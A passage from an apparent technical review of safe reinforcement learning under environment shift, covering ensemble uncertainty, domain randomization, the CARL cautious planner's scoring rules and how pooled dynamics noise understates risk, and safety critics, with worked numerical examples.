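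The researchers also suspect that averaging makes the agent's behaviour inconsistent. Suppose three members of an ensemble favour a run-up and a long jump, while two favour stopping at the edge. As their estimates change from step to step, the average might favour running, then braking, then jumping. The agent would take off too slowly and land in the lava, even though it would have survived by following any one member. This matters less on the small maps, because the agent has no momentum there.

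The ensemble was more useful for warning of catastrophes. The researchers combined the mean and standard deviation of the five agents' value estimates to predict whether a catastrophe would occur within 1 step or within 10, and tested the predictions on 1,000 unseen levels. The one-step predictions were much more accurate. After training on 10 levels, adding the standard deviation to the mean improved the one-step predictions. It helped less with the ten-step predictions, and less after training on 200 levels. The smaller benefit after 200 levels is what one would expect if the standard deviation reflects epistemic uncertainty, since agents trained on more levels have less of it.

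OATML proposes using such an alarm to call for human help. But in CoinRun, a warning one step before failure can come about four steps after the jump, when even a human could no longer prevent the failure. A useful warning has to come before the jump. Predictions that far ahead were worse, and the ensemble's spread improved them less.

### How many environments are enough

Training in more environments does help. *MetaDrive* (2021) introduced a driving simulator that assembles roads from blocks such as curves, ramps and roundabouts, and adds traffic of varying density. On unseen roads, agents trained on more of these scenarios reached their destination more often, and crashed and left the road less often. This held for two learning algorithms, with five training runs each. As with the lava maps, the test roads came from the same generator as the training roads.

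Researchers can easily overcount environments or test on ones the agent has already seen. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) trained agents on a pool of 10,000 MetaDrive scenarios, each generated from a numbered seed, and tested them on seeds 10000 to 10049. According to the paper, those seeds map back into the training pool, even though their numbers look new.

The number of environments needed also grows quickly with the number of factors that vary. In one *AffordSim* (2026) experiment, a robot learned to put a banana on a plate from simulated demonstrations in which the objects' positions varied. Widening the range from 10 cm to 15 cm at the same density increased the demonstrations from 300 to 675, because position on a table has two dimensions. With ten independent factors, making every range 1.5 times wider at the same density would take about 58 times as many environments.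 Neural networks can interpolate, so they seldom need such even coverage, but a designer who varies everything at once will leave large gaps.

Extra environments from the same range can fill these gaps but cannot extend the range. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests separately within and beyond the training range. For simulated running robots, it holds out some target speeds from within the range. For navigation tasks, it trains with obstacles and goals near the centre and tests on layouts outside the training distribution. According to the paper, the held-out speeds are the easier test. Passing that test alone shows only that an estimate of danger can interpolate within the training range.

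### Layouts and crowds

Layout is the easiest factor to vary, and a new layout can make an agent fail even when the physics stays the same. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) trained groups of three agents among three obstacles (six in three-dimensional worlds), then added agents and obstacles without enlarging the map. As the number of agents rose, all the comparison methods became unsafe, while the paper's own method, which builds constraints into the controller, stayed safe. Crowding creates situations that are rare with three agents, such as an agent having others on every side.

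A new layout can also make an agent stop moving, and the agent then looks safe if we only count crashes. In *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026), a standard constrained agent had catastrophes in 2% of episodes on unseen maps of the FormulaOne task, compared with 8% for the paper's own method. But the standard agent's average reward fell from about 40 in training to about 0.10 because it made almost no forward progress. There were only two training runs of the standard agent, but the drop in reward is too large for the 2% to reflect skill.

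### Pushes, noise and rough ground

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) tests a simulated four-legged robot while changing one condition at a time, and measures both falls and the quality of the risk estimate. The safety critic, an ensemble of five networks, predicts whether the robot will avoid a terminal failure for the next $H$ steps, instead of estimating a discounted probability over the whole future. A shield uses the ensemble's more pessimistic predictions to make minimal corrections to the robot's actions.

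In training, the robot walked on flat ground while the simulator varied its masses, joint properties, contact forces and starting position. The simulator also added sensor noise and delays, hid some joint signals, and pushed the robot. For the tests, Ju and colleagues doubled the strength of the pushes, made the ground uneven, or added random errors with a standard deviation of half the action range to the robot's actions.

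As pushes became more frequent, success fell gradually for every method. It fell fastest for a robot that had trained with the same kind of domain randomization but had no shield, more slowly for one with a shield that looked only one step ahead, and slowest for the robot with the new critic. Under action errors, the unshielded robot's success dropped sharply even when errors were rare, while success fell much less for both shielded robots.

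The training conditions may explain part of this difference. Ju and colleagues list weaker pushes among the variations in training, but not random errors in the actions. Varying mass and contact evidently did not prepare the unshielded robot for this new kind of disturbance. But the test errors were also very large, and no experiment compared robots trained with and without such errors.

The uneven ground was new to the critic as well. The next table compares it with SafeFall, an earlier method for predicting falls, with pushes in both conditions:

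| | New critic, flat | New critic, uneven | SafeFall, flat | SafeFall, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers missed | 8.0% | 17.6% | 16.8% | 24.8% |
| False alarms | 7.4% | 6.1% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| Steps of warning before failure | 30.0 | 24.8 | 12.1 | 16.8 |

On uneven ground, the new critic missed more than twice as many dangers, while its false alarms became slightly rarer. According to Ju and colleagues, disagreement within the ensemble rises in unfamiliar conditions, which should make the pessimistic estimate more cautious. These figures suggest that the disagreement did not rise enough to compensate. The critic still gave about half a second of warning, based on the robot's 50 steps a second. The absolute error rates may be unreliable, because they are hard to reconcile with the paper's overall accuracy of only 62% on flat ground and 58% on uneven ground.

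Ju and colleagues also varied $H$, the number of steps the critic looks ahead. With $H = 1$, the critic reacted too late, as the blocker would in CoinRun. With $H = 50$ (one second), it became too cautious, and in some conditions the robot succeeded less often than with a shorter horizon. The best compromise was $H = 25$ (half a second). They attribute the problems at long horizons to noisier training labels and more overfitting to the training conditions. This agrees with the CoinRun result that predictions of distant dangers transfer less well than predictions of close ones.

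The best form of critic depended on what had changed. One version used the simulator's undisturbed dynamics to predict the next state and then judged that state. The other took the proposed action as an input and judged its effect directly. Under strong pushes on uneven ground, the first version was sometimes badly wrong. It once predicted a safety score of about 0.5 when the next state's score was close to 1, so the shield interfered unnecessarily. The second version did better under those conditions, but worse when action errors were frequent.

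### Masses, friction and lost motors

Masses and friction deserve special attention because they move the boundary of the unavoidable-failure set. *ODYSSEY* (2025), a study of four-legged robots that carry an arm, varied the friction coefficient between 0.4 and 2.0. A car braking from 20 m/s would need 51 m to stop at the lowest value and 10 m at the highest.

But the evidence on these factors mostly measures performance and doesn't count violations. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared three sets of randomization ranges for a walking robot by how closely it followed a commanded forward speed. The typical error was 0.35 m/s with narrow ranges, 0.20 m/s with intermediate ones and 0.27 m/s with wide ones. A robot that follows the commanded speed poorly may still never fall, so these errors don't show which ranges are safest.

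Losing an actuator is a more abrupt change because it removes some actions altogether. If a four-legged robot uses its left front leg to catch itself and that leg's motor fails, some states from which it used to recover now lead to unavoidable failure. Neither varying the robot's mass by 20% nor hiding joint signals, as Ju and colleagues did in training, removes any actions. Hidden signals deprive the robot of information but leave its motors working. The Ant with two disabled legs in Anwar and colleagues' experiment stayed within its constraint, but it had trained with the disability. A designer who expects motors to fail has to disable motors in the source environments.

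### Appearance and new tasks

Changing the colour of a table doesn't change what is dangerous on it, but it can mislead an estimator that works from images. Designers therefore often vary lighting and backgrounds. Two studies suggest that this improves the robot's own performance less than varying where things are, though neither measured violations. In *AffordSim*, a policy called Pi 0.5 succeeded with a real banana in 50% of trials in its best setting, 30% without varied backgrounds and 10% without varied object positions, with only ten trials behind each figure. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) found that varying the background and lighting alone brought modest gains, varying the table height and camera position brought larger ones, and combining the two kinds of variation worked best.

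Choosing a risk predictor's inputs carefully can partly substitute for varying the scenery in the source environments. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares methods that predict whether a robot's attempt will fail from the first quarter of the attempt. It reports the area under the ROC curve, on which guessing scores 50. Some of the methods use the internal activations of the robot's policy, which mix information about the scene and the robot's behaviour. The only data that ActProbe's own method takes from the policy are the commands it sends. The method measures their size and how much each new plan departs from the previous one, and combines these measurements with the elapsed time and a description of the task.

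With a policy called $\pi_0$, the score of a leading activation-based method, SAFE-MLP, fell from 77.3 on tasks seen in training to 58.9 on new ones, while ActProbe's fell from 80.1 to 71.4. With another policy, OpenVLA, SAFE-MLP scored higher than ActProbe on familiar tasks (80.9 against 76.3) but lower on new ones (67.9 against 73.8), so a designer who compared them only on familiar tasks would have picked the one that transferred less well. The drop on new tasks occurred even with fifty recorded attempts per task. Huang and colleagues attribute it to overfitting, since a small detector can learn what the training scenes look like instead of what failure looks like.

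### Enough failures to learn from

As a policy improves, it fails less often, so a critic trained on recent experience gets fewer examples of failure and can stop detecting dangers it once detected. Ju and colleagues prevent this by storing unsafe experience separately and drawing four-fifths of every training batch from that store. The critic therefore continues to train on old falls after the robot has stopped falling in that way.

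They suggest that this also helps keep the critic calibrated, but changing the proportions of safe and unsafe examples tends to make calibration worse. Suppose 1% of the states that the robot visits lead to a fall within the horizon. If unsafe examples make up 80% of the training data, a network that fits those data will estimate a risk of about 80% for a state whose true risk is 1%, ignoring the other terms in the critic's training. The ranking of states stays the same, because the odds of a fall are multiplied by the same factor in every state, here 396. To correct the estimates, engineers would have to know how common failures are in the target environment.

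The source data also need the right kinds of failure, and evidence on how far one kind can substitute for another is mixed. *I-FailSense* (2025) trained a detector only on attempts in which a robot competently did something other than what it was instructed to do. The detector reached 89% accuracy on a dataset in which about 85% of the failures were control errors. *FailSafe* (2025) generated failures in simulation and trained a model to recognise and correct them. On a second type of robot arm, which it had not been trained on, the model raised success at stacking cubes from 56% to 76%.

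*FailBench* (2026) is less encouraging. It tests detectors on recordings from many separate collections, whereas each earlier benchmark used only one. Every detector specially trained on robot failures scored below every general-purpose model except the smallest. Five of the specialised detectors could be compared directly with the models they were built from, and all five did worse. Extra training on a narrow set of failures had apparently made them worse at recognising others. A good result on one collection of failures is therefore weak evidence about the next, even though these detectors judge recordings after the event, which ought to be easier than predicting a failure.

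### Hidden differences and excess caution

The effect of variation depends on whether the agent can observe it. Suppose half of the source cars brake at 8 m/s² and half at 4 m/s². At 20 m/s and 30 m from a wall, only the first kind can stop. An estimator that receives only position and speed will put the risk at 50%, assuming the driver brakes fully. Training on a million more cars from the same mix won't change that figure, although the true risk for any particular car is either 0 or 1. An estimator that also receives the braking rate, or a record of how the car responded to earlier braking, can distinguish the two kinds.

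An agent that must keep its risk below 1% but cannot tell which cars have weak brakes has to drive every car as if its brakes were weak, so wide variation makes its policy too cautious. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes the same effect in robots. A policy trained across very different dynamics may choose only actions that are safe for all of them, and so move too cautiously even on an ordinary robot. With the friction range from *ODYSSEY*, a car that cannot sense its grip would have to start braking 51 m from the wall, even if its tyres could stop it in 10 m. On a crowded road, it might never find a gap it considers safe.

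In the humanoid experiment, the narrow ranges gave the largest tracking error of the three, so choosing a narrow range is not enough by itself. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* recommends first measuring the important properties of the real robot, then varying each one only within the range that remains uncertain. If tests show that the car's friction coefficient is between 0.7 and 0.9, the car can begin braking at 29 m, because even the worst tyres in that range will stop it.

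Source environments with physically impossible combinations of parameters add caution without covering more real conditions. An object generally needs at least as much force to start sliding as to keep sliding, so a simulator that draws the static and sliding friction coefficients independently will produce surfaces that do not exist. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) avoids this by drawing the sliding coefficient first, then drawing the static coefficient from values at least as large. To make tuning easier, it also varies fewer parameters than an earlier project, over wider ranges. Varying the strength of the motors' response brought no clear benefit on the real bicycle. In simulation, policies trained with and without randomization performed about equally well, so the designers could not have used simulated scores alone to decide which variations to keep.

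## Predicting consequences and planning cautiously

An agent can use experience from several source environments to learn a model that predicts the consequences of actions. In the target environment, it can then simulate many plans with this model and reject those that might end badly. CARL (Cautious Adaptation in RL), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, works this way. Later methods have kept its pessimistic planning but represent the agent's uncertainty differently.

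### One model for all the source environments

CARL extends PETS, the planning method for which Chua and colleagues designed their ensemble of five networks. PETS learns and acts in one environment, whereas CARL trains the same kind of ensemble on many. Each environment is described by a variable $z$, such as the length of a pole or the width of a car, which the agent never observes.

Pretraining begins with random actions. At the start of each later episode, the program picks a source environment at random and trains the networks on everything recorded so far. The agent then pursues reward without special caution. At every step, it records the state, the action, the next state and whether that next state was catastrophic, and adds this record to the common pool. Pretraining ends after 50 such episodes of pole balancing, or 100 of driving.

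Each network outputs a Gaussian distribution over the next state and the probability that the next state is catastrophic. To choose an action, the planner generates 400 sequences of 25 actions and tests each one on a set of particles, which are simulated copies of the current state. For each particle, it draws a next state from a network's prediction, then feeds that state and the next action back into a network, repeating this until the sequence ends. With 20 particles, the number Chua and colleagues used, one round of this search takes 200,000 simulated steps. The planner then generates new sequences that resemble the best 40 and repeats the process. The agent carries out only the first action of the best sequence before it plans again.

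In the target environment, the agent uses the same networks and search but scores the sequences more cautiously. It adds its new experience to the pool and fine-tunes the networks on the old and new data together, which Zhang and colleagues found more stable. The drawback is that target data remain a small minority. In the pole task, ten target episodes would make up at most 16% of the pool's episodes, and a smaller share of its steps if they ended early in failure.

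### Two ways to score a risky plan

An ordinary PETS planner gives an action sequence $A$ the average of its particles' predicted rewards, $R(A)$. CARL's reward rule counts only the worst part of the predictions:

$$R_\gamma(A) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\, r^i \le v_{100-\gamma}(r)} r^i.$$

Here $N$ is the number of particles, $r^i$ is the predicted total reward of particle $i$, and $v_k(r)$ is the $k$th percentile of those rewards. The caution parameter $\gamma$ runs from 0, which keeps every particle, towards 100. Zhang and colleagues set it to 50, so the planner considers the worst half. With four particles, the effect on two possible actions might be:

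| Action | Predicted rewards | Mean of all four | Mean of the worst two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 10, 10, 10, -20 | 2.5 | -5 |
| Steady | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 |

The ordinary planner chooses the gamble, and the cautious one, which averages the worst two particles, chooses the steady action. The literal formula differs slightly from this average. It divides by all four particles instead of two, which halves both scores without changing their order. It also keeps every particle that ties with the cut-off. The gamble's median reward is 10, so in this example a planner using the literal formula would discard no particles and would still choose the gamble. Exact ties are rare among real predictions.

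The reward rule needs no safety labels, but it accounts only for harm that lowers the reward. If a car can save time by putting its wheels on the kerb, the rule may favour doing so. The rule can also penalise harmless variation. It would rank a steady predicted reward of 2 above predicted rewards of 8, 8, 1 and 1, even if none of those four outcomes involved a crash.

The state rule uses the safety labels to penalise danger separately:

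$$R_\lambda(A) = R(A) - \lambda g(A), \qquad g(A) = \sum_{i=1}^{H} \frac{\text{networks that predict a catastrophe at step } i}{\text{networks in the ensemble}}.$$

$H$ is the number of steps in the plan. A network counts as predicting a catastrophe if it assigns one a probability above a threshold $\beta$, which Zhang and colleagues set to 0.5. $g(A)$ is closer to an expected number of catastrophic steps than to a "predicted probability of catastrophic failure", as they call it, because it is a sum over steps and can exceed 1. For example, if two of the five networks predict a catastrophe at each of five steps, $g(A) = 5 \times 0.4 = 2$.

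Adding up the steps can rank plans in the wrong order. A plan scores $g(A) = 1$ if all five networks predict a crash at a single step, but $g(A) = 1.2$ if only one network predicts a crash for six steps in a row. The state rule then ranks the first plan above the second, even though all five networks predict that it will crash. Counting repeated contact makes little sense in the target environment, where the first catastrophe ends the episode.

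Zhang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 10,000 times the number of networks, so each warning from one network at one step carries a penalty of 10,000, a hundred times the bonus for reaching the goal in the driving task. In effect, the planner first minimises the number of warnings and uses reward only to choose between plans with the same number of warnings. It therefore uses $g(A)$ to rank plans, and whether $g(A)$ is an accurate probability matters little. But because of the threshold, the planner can miss a large risk. If all five networks estimate a 45% chance of catastrophe, none issues a warning and $g(A)$ is zero.

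Lowering the threshold didn't reliably reduce catastrophes. With $\beta = 0.25$, the driving agent often did not make the turn, and it sometimes hit edges of the road that it had not encountered in training. With $\beta = 0.75$, it collided with the edge most often as the car became wider.

### What the spread of predictions represents

Zhang and colleagues intend the ensemble to capture the agent's epistemic uncertainty about $z$. However, each network receives only the current state and action, so it cannot tell a long pole from a short one. If it learns the pooled data well, the variance of its prediction will be

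$$\text{Var}(s' \mid s,a) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\text{Var}(s' \mid s,a,z)\big] + \text{Var}_z\big(\mathbb{E}[s' \mid s,a,z]\big).$$

The first term is the randomness within an environment, and the second comes from differences between environments. In the target environment, $z$ has one fixed value, so the second term represents something the agent could learn, but the network's output treats the total as noise. With enough data, all five networks learn the same total, so their predictions agree even though the agent still does not know $z$. Young's warning about agreement within an ensemble applies here.

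Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Chua and colleagues calculate the effect on a long plan, but a simple example shows how large it can be. Suppose half of the source cars drift one unit left at every step, and the other half drift one unit right. After 25 steps, each car is 25 units off course, so the standard deviation across cars is 25 units. A network trained on all the cars together predicts an average drift of zero with a standard deviation of one unit per step. If the planner draws this noise anew at each step, the left and right movements largely cancel. Because the variances add, the standard deviation after 25 steps is only $\sqrt{25} = 5$ units. In general, the spread from a fixed unknown offset grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the spread from redrawn noise grows with the square root of that number.

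This can make a serious danger almost disappear from the planner's simulation. If there is a ditch 15 units to the left, half of the cars will drive into it. In the simulation, however, 15 units is three standard deviations, so only about one particle in 740 will go that far left, and a set of 20 particles will include none about 97% of the time. Neither of CARL's rules can account for a crash that doesn't occur in the simulation.

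How strongly this affects CARL depends on how its particles use the ensemble. Chua and colleagues describe two schemes. In TS1, each particle switches to a randomly chosen network at every step. In TS∞, it keeps the same network for the whole plan, so a disagreement between networks about the drift persists and its effect grows in proportion to the number of steps. Under both schemes, the planner redraws the Gaussian noise of each network at every step. If the total variance is 1 per step, the standard deviations after 25 steps are:

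| Share of the variance due to disagreement between networks | TS1 | TS∞ |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 5 |
| 10% | 5 | 9.2 |
| 50% | 5 | 18 |
| 100% | 5 | 25 |

Zhang and colleagues do not say which scheme they use, but the documentation of their code, *Cautious Adaptation for RL in Safety-Critical Settings (CARL)*, describes it as based on a PyTorch version of PETS. The original PETS code uses TS∞ with 20 particles by default, according to a copy of its documentation in Ecosyste.ms' *bartvlaatum/handful-of-trials*. CARL probably does the same, in which case the spread is too small only to the extent that its networks' predictions agree. More source data would tend to make those predictions agree more, so the planner could become less cautious without any new information about the target.

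There is some evidence that the spread was adequate in the driving task. Zhang and colleagues plotted the model's predictions for a fixed series of actions alongside the true paths of cars of various widths. The predicted paths came to match the true ones more closely during pretraining. However, they compared the paths by eye and did not measure how the spread grew with the length of the plan. Chua and colleagues found that the choice of particle scheme made little difference to performance, but they measured reward in single environments without a hidden $z$. They also warn that a network's predicted variance can take arbitrary values for inputs outside its training data, so the spread could be too wide or too narrow in a target environment that produces such inputs.

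Pooling affects the catastrophe predictor too. The source cars are between 0.05 and 0.1 wide. If a car drives parallel to the edge of the road with its centre 0.04 away, it touches the edge only if it is wider than 0.08, which is true of 40% of the source cars. A well-trained network that does not receive the width as an input will output a probability of 0.4, below the threshold for a warning. A target car 0.2 wide touches the edge when its centre is 0.1 away, a distance at which no source car did. The agent therefore could not have learned from the source labels alone how much room the wide car needs. Any extra clearance the agent left at the start must have come from uncertainty about the car's path, or from estimates that happened to be too high near the edge.

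### Poles, cars, joints and balls

Zhang and colleagues tested CARL in four simulated tasks, each with ten random seeds:

| Task | Source environments | Target environments | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | pole length 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.3, 0.6, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 | pole falls below the cart, or cart leaves the rail |
| Turning a corner in a car | car width 0.05 to 0.1 | 0.075, 0.1, 0.125, 0.15, 0.175, 0.2 | car touches the edge of the road |
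| Running with a disabled joint (half-cheetah) | a different joint disabled in each environment | front foot disabled | head touches the floor |
| Rotating two balls in a robotic hand | ball size 0.026 to 0.027 | 0.0255, 0.0265, 0.0275, 0.028, 0.0285, 0.029 | a ball drops |

The agent had ten episodes to adapt in each of the first three tasks, and fifteen rounds of 35 attempts with the hand. Zhang and colleagues report the highest reward the agent had achieved so far. Bad episodes don't lower this score, so an agent that crashes nine times and succeeds once can score as well as one that succeeds every time.

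The experiments compared CARL with three other approaches. The most similar, MB + Finetune, used the same source environments and fine-tuning but planned with the ordinary average reward. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) trained a policy against an opponent that disturbed it, using either 2 or 20 times as many pretraining episodes as CARL. PPO-MAML trained a policy specifically to adapt quickly and used 1,500 times as many episodes as CARL. PPO-MAML did not train stably in the driving and hand tasks, and RARL could not learn the hand task, so the comparisons on those tasks are incomplete.

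The state rule was most successful in the driving task. With the widest car, every other method hit the edge in nearly every round. The agent with the state rule collided much less often and improved as it adapted. It was the only one that could complete the turn, which it did by driving slowly and swinging wide. Sometimes it swung out very wide, backed up and finished the turn.

In the half-cheetah task, the state rule reached a reward of about 1,400 with the fewest catastrophes. MB + Finetune and the longer-trained version of RARL came close to 1,200, but the RARL agent hit its head in every round. In the hand task, the state rule dropped fewer balls than MB + Finetune at all six sizes and earned more reward at five of them.

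Pole balancing shows the limits of caution. Within the training range, caution helped little and slightly hurt performance, so MB + Finetune did slightly better than the state rule. With poles of length 1.5 or more, CARL only delayed failure. At a length of 2.5, its two rules reached rewards above 70, while the other methods barely improved. To avoid a fall, a cautious planner still needs a model accurate enough to identify an action that prevents it.

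The student project *caution params* gives a rough independent check by rerunning the pole task with a slightly modified version of the original code. It was done for a course at TU Berlin in the winter of 2022/23, according to CARL-blog's *About* page. It tried three settings for each rule. At a pole length of 1, every setting eventually earned more than 190 in episodes of 200 steps, and the state rule caused at most one catastrophe during adaptation. At 1.5, only the reward rule with $\gamma = 70$ ever avoided a catastrophe, and only in the last round. At 2, every setting failed in every round. On the same 200-step scale, CARL's score of just over 70 with the longest pole still means that the pole fell early.

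Doubling or halving the penalty $\lambda$ is unlikely to change how cautious the state rule is, contrary to the project's conclusion. Even the halved penalty outweighs all the reward that a 25-step plan can earn, so the planner should rank the plans in almost the same order at all three strengths. The project used one run per setting, so small differences mean little, and those observed between the three strengths are probably due to chance.

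In Zhang and colleagues' results, the reward rule performed poorly in two of the four tasks. It scored only 750 in the half-cheetah task, well below MB + Finetune. In the hand task, it matched MB + Finetune within the training range, but outside that range it earned less reward and dropped more balls. The hand experiment used a different planner, with three deterministic networks. These predict a single next state with no noise, so they have to average over the hidden ball size. Unless the three networks disagree, every particle follows the same path and the worst half is no different from the rest, which may partly explain the poor result with the hand.

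Only the state rule learns from safety labels, so its advantage over MB + Finetune could come from those labels, from its use of the ensemble's uncertainty, or from both. The reward rule uses the predicted uncertainty without the labels, and its results are mixed. The experiments did not include a version with the labels but only a single network, which would have separated the two explanations. They therefore give stronger evidence that an agent can carry a useful warning system into a new environment than that the ensemble's uncertainty makes that system useful.

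### Making the hidden difference explicit

One remedy for the problem with pooled noise is to give the model an input that represents the environment. *Efficient transfer learning and online adaptation with latent variable models* (2018) did this before CARL, though without a safety constraint. Its dynamics model includes a latent variable, a quantity the agent can't observe directly but infers from what happens. The agents learned within tens of episodes across related environments and could adapt to changing dynamics. *Generalized Hidden Parameter MDPs Transferable Model-based RL in a Handful of Trials* (2020) also models hidden parameters. According to the paper, flexible networks overfit their data and make overconfident predictions, and the problem is worse when the agent has to transfer to new tasks.

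A planner can use a latent variable to correct the spread in the drifting-car example. It draws a value once for each particle and keeps it for the whole plan, so about half of the particles drift steadily left and end up in the ditch. Once the agent has seen the real car drift right, it can stop drawing values for cars that drift left, without retraining the model on a pool in which almost all the data come from other cars. But the model has learned the variable's effect only within the source range, so it may not extrapolate correctly from a pole of 0.8 to one of 2.5.

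*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to safety. While the agent acts, a function encoder summarises the observed transitions as a small set of numbers that describe the current dynamics. A shield uses these numbers to forecast the risk of each action and filters out unsafe ones. It uses conformal prediction to set a margin for error based on the errors in earlier predictions. The agent also learns during training to avoid unsafe states, so it does not depend on the shield alone.

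Kwon and colleagues report that their method balances reward and safety better than the methods they compared it with, including under unseen friction and gravity, with only a modest increase in computing time. They also prove bounds on the average cost that depend on the shield's prediction errors, but individual crashes can still occur within these bounds. The agent has no evidence about the target's dynamics until it observes transitions there, so it still needs some initial caution of the kind CARL provides.

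### Separating noise from error

In PETS, each particle's simulated trajectory, or rollout, mixes the environment's randomness with the model's own errors. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces Infoprop, which separates the two. Infoprop treats the model as a noisy communication channel, with the environment's behaviour as the signal and the model's error as the noise. It estimates the signal, continues the rollout from that estimate, and separately tracks how much model error has corrupted the trajectory.

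*All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) illustrates the difference on a one-dimensional random walk. The standard particles spread too widely as model errors accumulate, while the Infoprop rollouts stay close to the true behaviour. With the drifting cars, the standard particles spread too narrowly because the method treated a fixed difference as fresh noise. In the random walk, the noise is fresh, but the method adds its own errors to it. A planner therefore can't correct the spread by making it wider or narrower everywhere.

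Infoprop assumes that the model's bias is negligible and that its estimate of the environment's randomness is consistent. A model trained on data pooled from many sources can violate the first assumption in a new target. For example, if the target car always drifts left and the model predicts no drift on average, the error has the same sign at every step, so it doesn't average out.

In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent uses Infoprop rollouts to learn safe behaviour. It stops a rollout when the accumulated uncertainty becomes too large, but does not count this as a failure. CARL follows every plan to its full length, even if the later predictions are unreliable. Stopping early prevents bad predictions from misleading the agent but, like any short horizon, it can miss dangers that appear later.

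*Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a simpler test, in which the planner stops a rollout once any two networks' predictions differ by more than a fixed amount. In an experiment with a simulated arm, planning without this limit did worse than the policy it was supposed to improve, because the planner exploited errors in the model. But the test detects only disagreement, so it will not stop a rollout when all the networks have learned the same pooled noise.

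*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) finds the same dependence in the released code of RWM-U, a learned simulator for training robots. The code calculates both the noise that the networks predict and the disagreement between them, but it lowers the agent's reward only for disagreement and never uses the predicted noise. That is reasonable if the noise is real randomness. But if the model was trained on environments that differ in a hidden way, the predicted noise may reflect most of the agent's uncertainty about its target.

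Disagreement can also be misleading over long rollouts. World models often predict in a latent space, a compressed description of the state that the network learns. *Biased Dreams* found that in one widely used kind of latent model, disagreement about the next step stopped reflecting the error that had built up over a long rollout, and the agent overestimated its reward. The networks' predictions can therefore agree at every step of a plan even when they are far from what would really happen.

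### Pessimism without long plans

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* keeps CARL's pessimism but applies it to cost. At each step, the method adds to the predicted cost an amount proportional to the model's uncertainty about the next state. If the agent also has to learn which states are costly, the method adds a second amount for uncertainty about the cost. A plan that enters unfamiliar states therefore gets a high predicted cost even if no network predicts a catastrophe, whereas CARL's state rule would not penalize it. The method's guarantee requires a calibrated model, which here means that the true outcome lies within the model's stated uncertainty. Other methods apply a similar penalty to disagreement between simulators.

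Another approach is to rely less on planning when the model is poor. In *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025), the agent switches between planning in a world model and following a policy. It uses the planner's action only when that action is predicted to be safer and bring more reward than the policy's action. Its safety threshold changes as the agent becomes more capable. Latyshev and colleagues report significant improvements over methods that don't adapt in this way. CARL has no policy to fall back on, so it has to choose the best plan according to its model, even if every plan is bad.

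*When World Models Lie* (2026) replaces the search for a plan with a learned value function that marks unsafe states. A safety filter uses this function to decide when to intervene. The training data were 3,000 scripted attempts at a simulated robot task, of which 1,286 failed. During deployment, the agent compares the world model's predictions with what it observes and adjusts the value function according to the errors. The tests covered ordinary model errors and deliberate mismatches between the model and the observations. UNISafe, an alternative method, also kept the robot safe, but often drove it into unfamiliar states from which it could not recover.

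All these methods depend on a model of the dynamics. *MESA* (2021) instead trains a safety critic on recorded transitions from the source environments, so that the critic can adapt quickly to a small set of recordings from the target. The agent can then estimate the danger of an action without simulating its consequences. In a later comparison, CARL performed worse than this kind of method.

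## Learning the probability of failure directly

A safety critic estimates the discounted probability of failure directly, so an agent can check 100 possible actions with 100 neural network outputs. CARL's planner, by comparison, simulates about 200,000 steps in each round of its search. But the source environment's dynamics are built into the critic's estimate, and the agent cannot later separate them from the estimate.

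### The equation and the threshold

Suppose the first failure happens $T$ steps from now and ends the episode. The critic's value is the average of $\gamma^T$, where the discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and an episode without a failure counts as zero. If the agent is already in a failure state, $T$ is 0 and the value is 1. Otherwise, one step passes and $T-1$ steps remain, so the value is $\gamma$ times the average value at the next step. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, combine the two cases in one equation:

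$$Q(s,a) = I(s) + (1 - I(s))\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big].$$

Here $I(s)$ is 1 in the failure set and 0 elsewhere, the next state $s'$ comes from the dynamics, and the next action $a'$ comes from the policy. Training only requires a label for whether each recorded state was a failure. For each recorded step, training moves the network's output towards the right-hand side of the equation, calculated from the recorded next state. High values therefore appear first just before the recorded failures and then spread back to earlier states.

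The agent uses the critic by refusing any action with a value above a threshold. For example, a car might be drifting towards a ditch at 0.5 m per step under a policy that does nothing to stop it. The discount is 0.7 and the threshold is 0.2. At 2.5 m from the ditch, failure is certain in five steps, so the critic's value is $0.7^5 = 0.17$ and the agent carries on. At 2 m the value is $0.7^4 = 0.24$, and the agent has to choose another action, such as steering away. If four steps are enough to steer away, the threshold works well in the source environment.

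In the target environment the road is slippery, and the car drifts 1.25 m per step. From 2.5 m away it reaches the ditch in two steps, so the true value is $0.7^2 = 0.49$. But the critic receives the same position and action, so it still returns 0.17 and the agent carries on. At 1.25 m the critic returns 0.34 and the agent blocks the action, when the car is one step from the ditch.

Even in the source environment, the value is an ordinary probability only if $\gamma$ is 1. With a discount of 0.7, a value of 0.17 can mean certain failure in five steps or a 24% chance of failure in the next step. The value can also stay below the threshold indefinitely when a small risk is repeated. At the same discount, a robot with a 4.7% chance of falling at every step always has a value just under 0.1, although it will fall after about 21 steps on average.

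### SQRL: a critic from one task to the next

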